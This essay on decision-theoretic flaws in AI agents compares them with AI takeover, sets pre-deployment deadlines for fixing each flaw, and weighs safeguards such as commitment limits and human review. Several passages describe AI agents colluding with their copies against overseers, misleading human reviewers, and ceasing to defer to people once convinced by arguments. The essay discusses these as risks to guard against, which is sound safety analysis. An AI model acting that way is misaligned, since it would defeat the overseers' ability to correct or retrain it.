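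They offer a simple model in which the future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. If decision theory is one of the five, getting it exactly right would double the expected value to about 6%. The same is true of each of the other factors.

This is compatible with Christiano's argument, which rules out a hundred such factors but not five. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that if there were hundreds, the average future might be worth about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. In the simple model, 67 factors are enough to reduce the value that much. But perfecting one of the 67 would only double a value that is practically zero, so nearly all the expected value would again lie in whatever robust worlds there are.

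The result also depends on how much damage a bad decision theory can do. Treating the factor as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 means assuming that the average future loses half its value to this one cause. If the factor always lies between 0.9 and 1, a perfect decision theory adds only about 5% to the expected value. The model therefore shows how large losses could arise, but it is not independent evidence that decision theory causes them.

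### Comparison with an AI takeover

Many people who work on AI safety worry much more about an AI with bad aims seizing power than about decision-theoretic failures. In an exchange with Dai, one commenter called threats and commitment races an exotic failure mode and a much lower priority than takeover, partly because an AI that can modify itself might well solve the problem before anyone exploited it. In his 2023 list, Christiano gave takeover a probability of 22% and gave 15% to other ways of messing up the future, a category that covers driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and "making unwise commitments". If, purely for illustration, a tenth of that 15% came from unwise commitments, their probability would be 1.5%, about one fifteenth of the figure for takeover.

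The problem can still deserve attention despite its lower rank. In the 2019 conversation, Christiano estimated that good preparation could cut the loss from misalignment from 10% to 5% of the future's value, and that one more researcher could contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. If decision-theoretic flaws would reduce that value by 1% and research could halve this loss, an extra researcher would have to contribute a hundredth of the improvement to do as much good. That is possible only if progress on the problem is much easier or far fewer people are working on it.

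The comparison also assumes that people can tell the two risks apart. Suppose an AI with good aims protects a country, and a rival with bad aims makes a threat that the first AI is known to give in to. If the rival gains control this way, most observers would call the result a takeover, though a flaw in the first AI's decision procedure made it possible. An agent with good aims and an unbounded utility function might also seize power, because it needs every available resource to pursue a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Its developers would see a takeover and might look for a fault in its aims that isn't there.

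How people count such cases depends partly on whose problem they think it is. Christiano told Filan that if AI systems run most of the world and a nuclear war follows after many generations of rapid change, one could call the war an AI risk in the sense that nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. He thinks such dangers are mainly problems for the civilisation that exists by then. On this view, much of the harm from bargaining failures between later AI systems wouldn't be attributed to how people built the first ones. But people would still be responsible for flaws that the first systems couldn't repair, such as a vulnerability to anyone who holds an old copy of their code.

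Reducing one risk can increase the other, since agents that cooperate with their copies may also collude against their overseers. Suppose that making agents cooperate would prevent the rival agents' whole expected loss of 0.72% but raise the probability of takeover from 22% to 23%. If the bargaining involved everything of value and a takeover would destroy nearly all of it, the change would do more harm than good. It would be a net benefit if the developer could keep the increase in takeover probability below about 0.7 percentage points by monitoring the agents with a different model.

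## What must be settled before deployment

Estimates of the loss vary too widely to tell a developer which flaws to fix before she releases an agent. She can still set a deadline for each flaw by asking three questions:

- Can anyone undo the loss?
- Can the trigger situation arise before a repair?
- Does the repair rely on the faulty part?

A purchasing agent that overpays suppliers who can predict it will probably meet such a supplier before anyone fixes the flaw. But the company loses only money, and the developer can retrain the agent whether or not it agrees, so she can fix the flaw after release. If an agent with permanent control of a country's defences gives in to a threat, the country may never recover what the agent gave up. If only the agent can change its code, any repair also depends on the judgement that caused the loss. The developer therefore has to remove the flaw before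 the agent takes control.

Taking away an agent's power to do something is often faster than repairing the agent. Suppose a developer learns of a flaw that is triggered by one deal in 100,000, and her agent makes 10,000 deals a day. If retraining takes 30 days, she should expect the flaw to be triggered three times in the meantime, with a 95% chance of at least once. If she can stop the agent from making such deals within an hour, she should expect it to be triggered 0.004 times.

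### A deadline for each flaw

The table groups the main flaws by the event before which each must be repaired. The last column assumes that the agent has to repair itself. As long as developers can retrain it, they don't need the agent to approve the change using the part that is faulty.

| Settle before | Flaw | Can anyone undo the loss? | Can the trigger arise before a repair? | Does self-repair rely on the faulty part? |
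|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Pays anyone who promises enough | Only if it staked little | Yes, one message is enough | Yes |
| First use | Treats small risks as zero | Not if people die | Yes, in ordinary work | Yes |
| Dealings with capable predictors | Gives in to threats | Not always | Yes, once others have its code | Yes, if they keep old copies |
| Binding commitments | Commits before it knows enough | Not after a war | Yes, in its first contest | Yes |
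| Self-modification | Builds a successor with the same weakness, such as Son-of-CDT | Not if the successor resists changes | Yes, at the first rewrite | Yes |
| Lasting control | Stakes everything on a long shot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting control | Obeys imagined simulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting control | Never trades with distant civilisations | Perhaps, by starting later | Unclear | Yes, under CDT |
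| Can wait | Overpays a seller who predicts it, or pays for good news | Yes, with money | Yes | Yes, after the prediction or the letter |
| Can wait | Defects against its copies over small sums | Yes, with money | Yes, from the first day | Yes, once the copies exist |
| Can wait | Loses bets after its memory is erased | Yes, with money | Yes | Not if it plans ahead |
| Can wait | Never collects what it has saved | Mostly, if a person orders it to collect | Yes | Yes |

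The lowest-priority flaws can wait only if the agent has a spending limit and developers can still retrain it. Without the limit, a single letter about a scandal could cost $100 million. If developers can no longer retrain the agent, even its habit of defecting against its copies may become permanent.

The developer controls some of these deadlines better than others. She decides when an agent may sign binding contracts, rewrite its own code or hold power that nobody can take back, and withholding these powers postpones the problem without solving it. But she can't control when a capable predictor appears, because a supplier can rent the same model on the day of its release and use it to predict the agent, and a thief may already have its code. The safest deadline for an agent that will face serious threats is therefore before its first release. If she misses it, retraining should still help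 as long as potential attackers hear about it, because they can't reliably use old code to predict an agent that somebody else has changed.

### How much theory has to come first

Soares and Fallenstein, who set the most demanding condition, want a formal account of what makes a decision good before anyone relies on a practical procedure. They argue that someone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to write shortcuts for finding it.

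Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if very capable systems arrive before the theory is complete. Developers might then have the system work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think. But the developers would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that present theory is good enough even for that. If developers settled for causal decision theory (CDT) instead, a programmer would still have to specify which part of the machine counts as the action, and allow for actions that take so much computation that the machine overheats.

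A complete theory could take a very long time to develop. Updateless choice works well for an agent that starts with a list of everything it might learn. But logical induction, a leading theory of uncertainty about mathematics, describes a reasoner that starts out ignorant and keeps adding new structure to its beliefs. Nobody has combined the two satisfactorily.

Agents that reason well about each other can also get stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose each of two players suspects that the other will cooperate 1% of the time if they do the same, and will always defect if they don't. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player averages 1.01 by cooperating 1% of the time and only 1 by always defecting. Both therefore cooperate 1% of the time, although they would earn 2 each if both always cooperated.

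Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, described a less demanding aim. He said the institute worked on decision theory to remove confusion about how good reasoning works, not to have developers install a particular theory. Evolution produced people who can reason about chance without anyone understanding probability theory, but an engineer building such a reasoner without the theory would struggle to predict which designs would work or to find the cause of a fault. Soares made a similar comparison with rocketry, where knowing the law of gravity isn't enough to build a rocket but makes the job much easier.

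*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes this argument from two with more ambitious aims. The first aim is a theory that would let people satisfactorily understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, so that developers could then build that system. The second is a theory that would let people do this for every advanced AI system, however it was made.

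Companies now build agents by training networks whose internal reasoning they only partly understand. A theory that produced one safe design would help only if developers switched to that design, and a theory that covered every trained network seems far off. Removing confusion is a more realistic aim before the early deadlines, because developers can use even partial understanding to think of triggers and choose restrictions. The most modest argument that Rice and Manheim list is similar. They illustrate it with Wei Dai's view that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures could fail.

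Yudkowsky's case for allowing a CDT agent to do a bounded task also depends on its builder understanding the alternatives. He imagines a first system whose job is to stop the next one, built three months later with bad aims, from destroying the world. He compares its builder to a programmer choosing between quicksort and mergesort, a simpler way to sort a list. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, and would have much less trust in one who chose mergesort because it seemed the best method they could grasp.

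His restrictions on the agent's reasoning and self-modification deal with several flaws in the table. An agent that considers only what is near in space, time and probability won't risk everything on a very unlikely payoff or try to please distant simulators. An agent that can't rewrite itself freely is less likely to build a flawed successor. But the limit on probability has to be loose enough that the agent doesn't treat small everyday risks as zero. None of these restrictions protects a purchasing agent from a nearby supplier who has rented the same model.

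### Whether people can postpone the question

Paul Christiano would leave more of these questions open. He favours agents that take actions their human overseers would approve of, because developers could build them without first settling how to treat tiny probabilities or which decision theory is right. In an exchange with Dai, he said that people need an answer only when a real choice depends on it and a mistake would be very bad, such as when they face a small probability of a very large payoff.

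Christiano guessed that humanity could do many centuries' worth of thinking, at its present rate, before it needed to get any of these questions right. He thought the questions together might make a 5% difference over the next few hundred years of such thinking, but called this estimate unstable.

Those centuries of thinking may take only months. If AI systems do as much thinking in a day as humanity now does in a year, they will get through 200 years of it in less than seven months. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, estimates that perhaps a year or less will pass between the automation of AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. During that time, work on decision theory would have to compete for AI labour with alignment research, defence against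 biological and computer attacks, and efforts to adapt political institutions.

Dai's main objection was that agents which depend on people would lose to fully autonomous ones, for example in warfare, negotiation and self-improvement. Christiano replied that oversight might add less than 1% to an agent's costs. That could well be true of most work, but a low average cost doesn't rule out a large disadvantage in a commitment race. If an agent has to wait an hour for a person's approval and its rival can commit in a second, the delay may decide the outcome.

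Companies may also fail to postpone deployment when they should. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) argues that company leaders and governments will probably hold back an AI only for problems they understand. Solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve obscure ones. Dai's companion list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes decision theory and how bargaining interacts with uncertainty about mathematics. If Dai's argument is right, getting leaders to understand such a problem is almost as good as solving it.

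One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for an obvious problem. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also asked which philosophical problems can't wait if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. The deadlines above suggest that most can wait, except those where a mistake could cause an irreversible loss, which must be solved before the agent is able to cause that loss by itself. For example, if a corrigible agent starts a war because it has a bad theory of bargaining, giving it a better theory later won't reverse the war.

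Dai would rather AI systems become competent at philosophy before they gain great power. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many questions that people find hard. In the exchange with Christiano, Dai favoured AI systems that can correct their own philosophical errors, as people can, over having people answer all the questions in advance and program in the answers. He considered the approach he favoured a long shot.

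### Handing the question to an AI

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, expected the first powerful AI systems to be not much more capable than people, and thought ordinary alignment methods would be enough to make them safe. He proposed that people use those systems to help develop the theory before building much stronger ones.

This plan looks more practical in 2026 in one respect, because AI systems now prove major theorems. A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of such a proof, but nothing comparable can confirm an answer in decision theory. A proof checker could confirm that one-boxing earns $990,000 on average under stated assumptions, but not that average earnings are the right measure of a choice. It would also accept the proof that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, because every step of that proof is valid.

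This difficulty underlies Yudkowsky's 2012 objection to having an AI answer philosophical questions that its makers can't. He asked readers to imagine a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

Dai asked in reply whether a single procedure might solve all philosophical problems. He argued that without one, people had no realistic chance of solving enough problems themselves before somebody built a general AI. He said that each advance revealed more problems, and that there was no good way to check that it was an advance. Yudkowsky thought a single procedure very unlikely, though he remarked that science had turned out to be a single procedure for solving all empirical problems.

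Dai's worry about checking extended to human philosophers, and he feared that Yudkowsky's team would reach wrong answers and believe they were right. Cryptographers had often relied on formal definitions of security that turned out years later to be wrong, even though hundreds of people had been looking for faults in each other's work. Yudkowsky thought that the answer to a simple confusion usually looks obvious once somebody has found it. If so, people could recognise a good answer from an AI even if they could not have found it themselves, which weakens his own case against delegation. But if Dai is right, a person's or an AI's confidence in an answer is weak evidence that it is correct until many others have tried to find faults in it.

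In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay rates current models above most philosophy undergraduates and below doctoral students. It proposes that human philosophers train AIs slightly better than themselves, that those AIs judge the next generation, and so on. Judges would grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

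The ladder works only if judges at every level can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. If each generation has a 95% chance of judging well enough, the chance that ten in a row do so is only about 60%. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. The discussion also covers whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

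Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and math problems, and trust its methods on questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that methods that are good for one kind of question may be bad for the other.

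This plan is particularly hard to apply to decision theory. CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same choices in nearly all situations, so an AI using any of them could have an excellent record on checkable questions. Developers could add Newcomb-like problems and measure what each AI earned, but the result would depend on whether they varied only the act or the whole decision procedure.

An AI can still do useful work that people can check, such as searching for a series of offers that takes money from an agent. If it claims to have found one, a developer can run the agent, make the offers and count the money. This search would be a safer first task for an AI than choosing the correct decision theory. Finding nothing after a long search would be much weaker evidence than finding an exploit, because the AI might not have thought of the right offer.

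### Interim measures and their costs

Until these questions are answered, developers can limit an agent's commitments. They might allow only promises that expire after a week, or require a person to sign any commitment above a set amount. In the earlier contest over 100 hours of computing time, an agent forbidden to lock in seems to lose five hours if it estimates a 10% chance that its rival will lock in. But if the rival actually locks in half the time, waiting earns the agent 45 hours and locking in earns only 30, so the restriction helps it.

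A complete ban on commitments would also rule out useful ones, such as paying for goods after delivery or refusing to give in to blackmail. Developers could permit a short list of these and leave the rest open to revision. Even a promise to revise can be too narrow. Suppose an agent commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" using its present method of assigning probabilities. If the agent later finds that this method was wrong, it will still have to use it to judge what a wiser version would have wanted.

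Human approval of unusual bargains is a second safeguard, but it depends on the agent noticing what is unusual. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deals a day and sends one in 1,000 to a person. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes five hours a day. If one deal in 100,000 is a real trigger and the agent flags 90% of those, fewer than 1% of the flagged deals will be real triggers. The reviewer may well stop reading carefully, and the agent will still miss a trigger about once every 100 days.

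Shah thinks an AI could learn what to ask about, much as employees learn which decisions need a manager's approval. People could then gradually give it more freedom as they worked out what they wanted. Dai objects that a human reviewer resembles a badly designed AI full of security holes. A much more capable system could unintentionally mislead the reviewer by asking about something beyond their understanding. To avoid this, it would have to break the choice into small questions that a person can safely answer, and doing that well is hard.

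The reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent. If someone has already released a virus and demands $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage, a sensible reviewer might approve the payment. An attacker who can predict this approval will attack, just as if the agent had decided alone. To deter such attacks, the company has to set its policy on threats beforehand and stop the reviewer from making exceptions under pressure.

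Christiano has suggested a simple rule that could help both people and agents. When making a decision, they should consider its direct consequences and the consequences of others having expected it. For example, someone thinking of revealing a secret should remember that nobody would have told it to a person known to reveal secrets. The rule favours refusing blackmail and paying the driver who rescues the hitchhiker. He regards it as a first approximation, since an agent that follows it still has to judge who is predicting it, and may refuse blackmail too often if many attackers would make threats however it responds.

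Developers could require the agent to get people's agreement before it takes any irreversible action based on long shots, supposed simulators or trades with distant civilisations. This rule would probably do little harm at first, since few real choices depend on these questions. It would do more harm if a valuable opportunity had a deadline, or if a rival acted while people were still debating. People may also fail to agree, so developers would have to decide in advance whose approval counts.

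An agent's deference to people may become harder to maintain as the agent improves. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that deference is hard to justify to an AI that is better than people at philosophy and strategy. An agent that defers only because it finds the arguments for deference convincing may stop deferring once it finds a better argument against it. Developers would therefore have to keep the ability to stop or retrain the agent even when it disagrees, and they would sometimes overrule an agent that was right.
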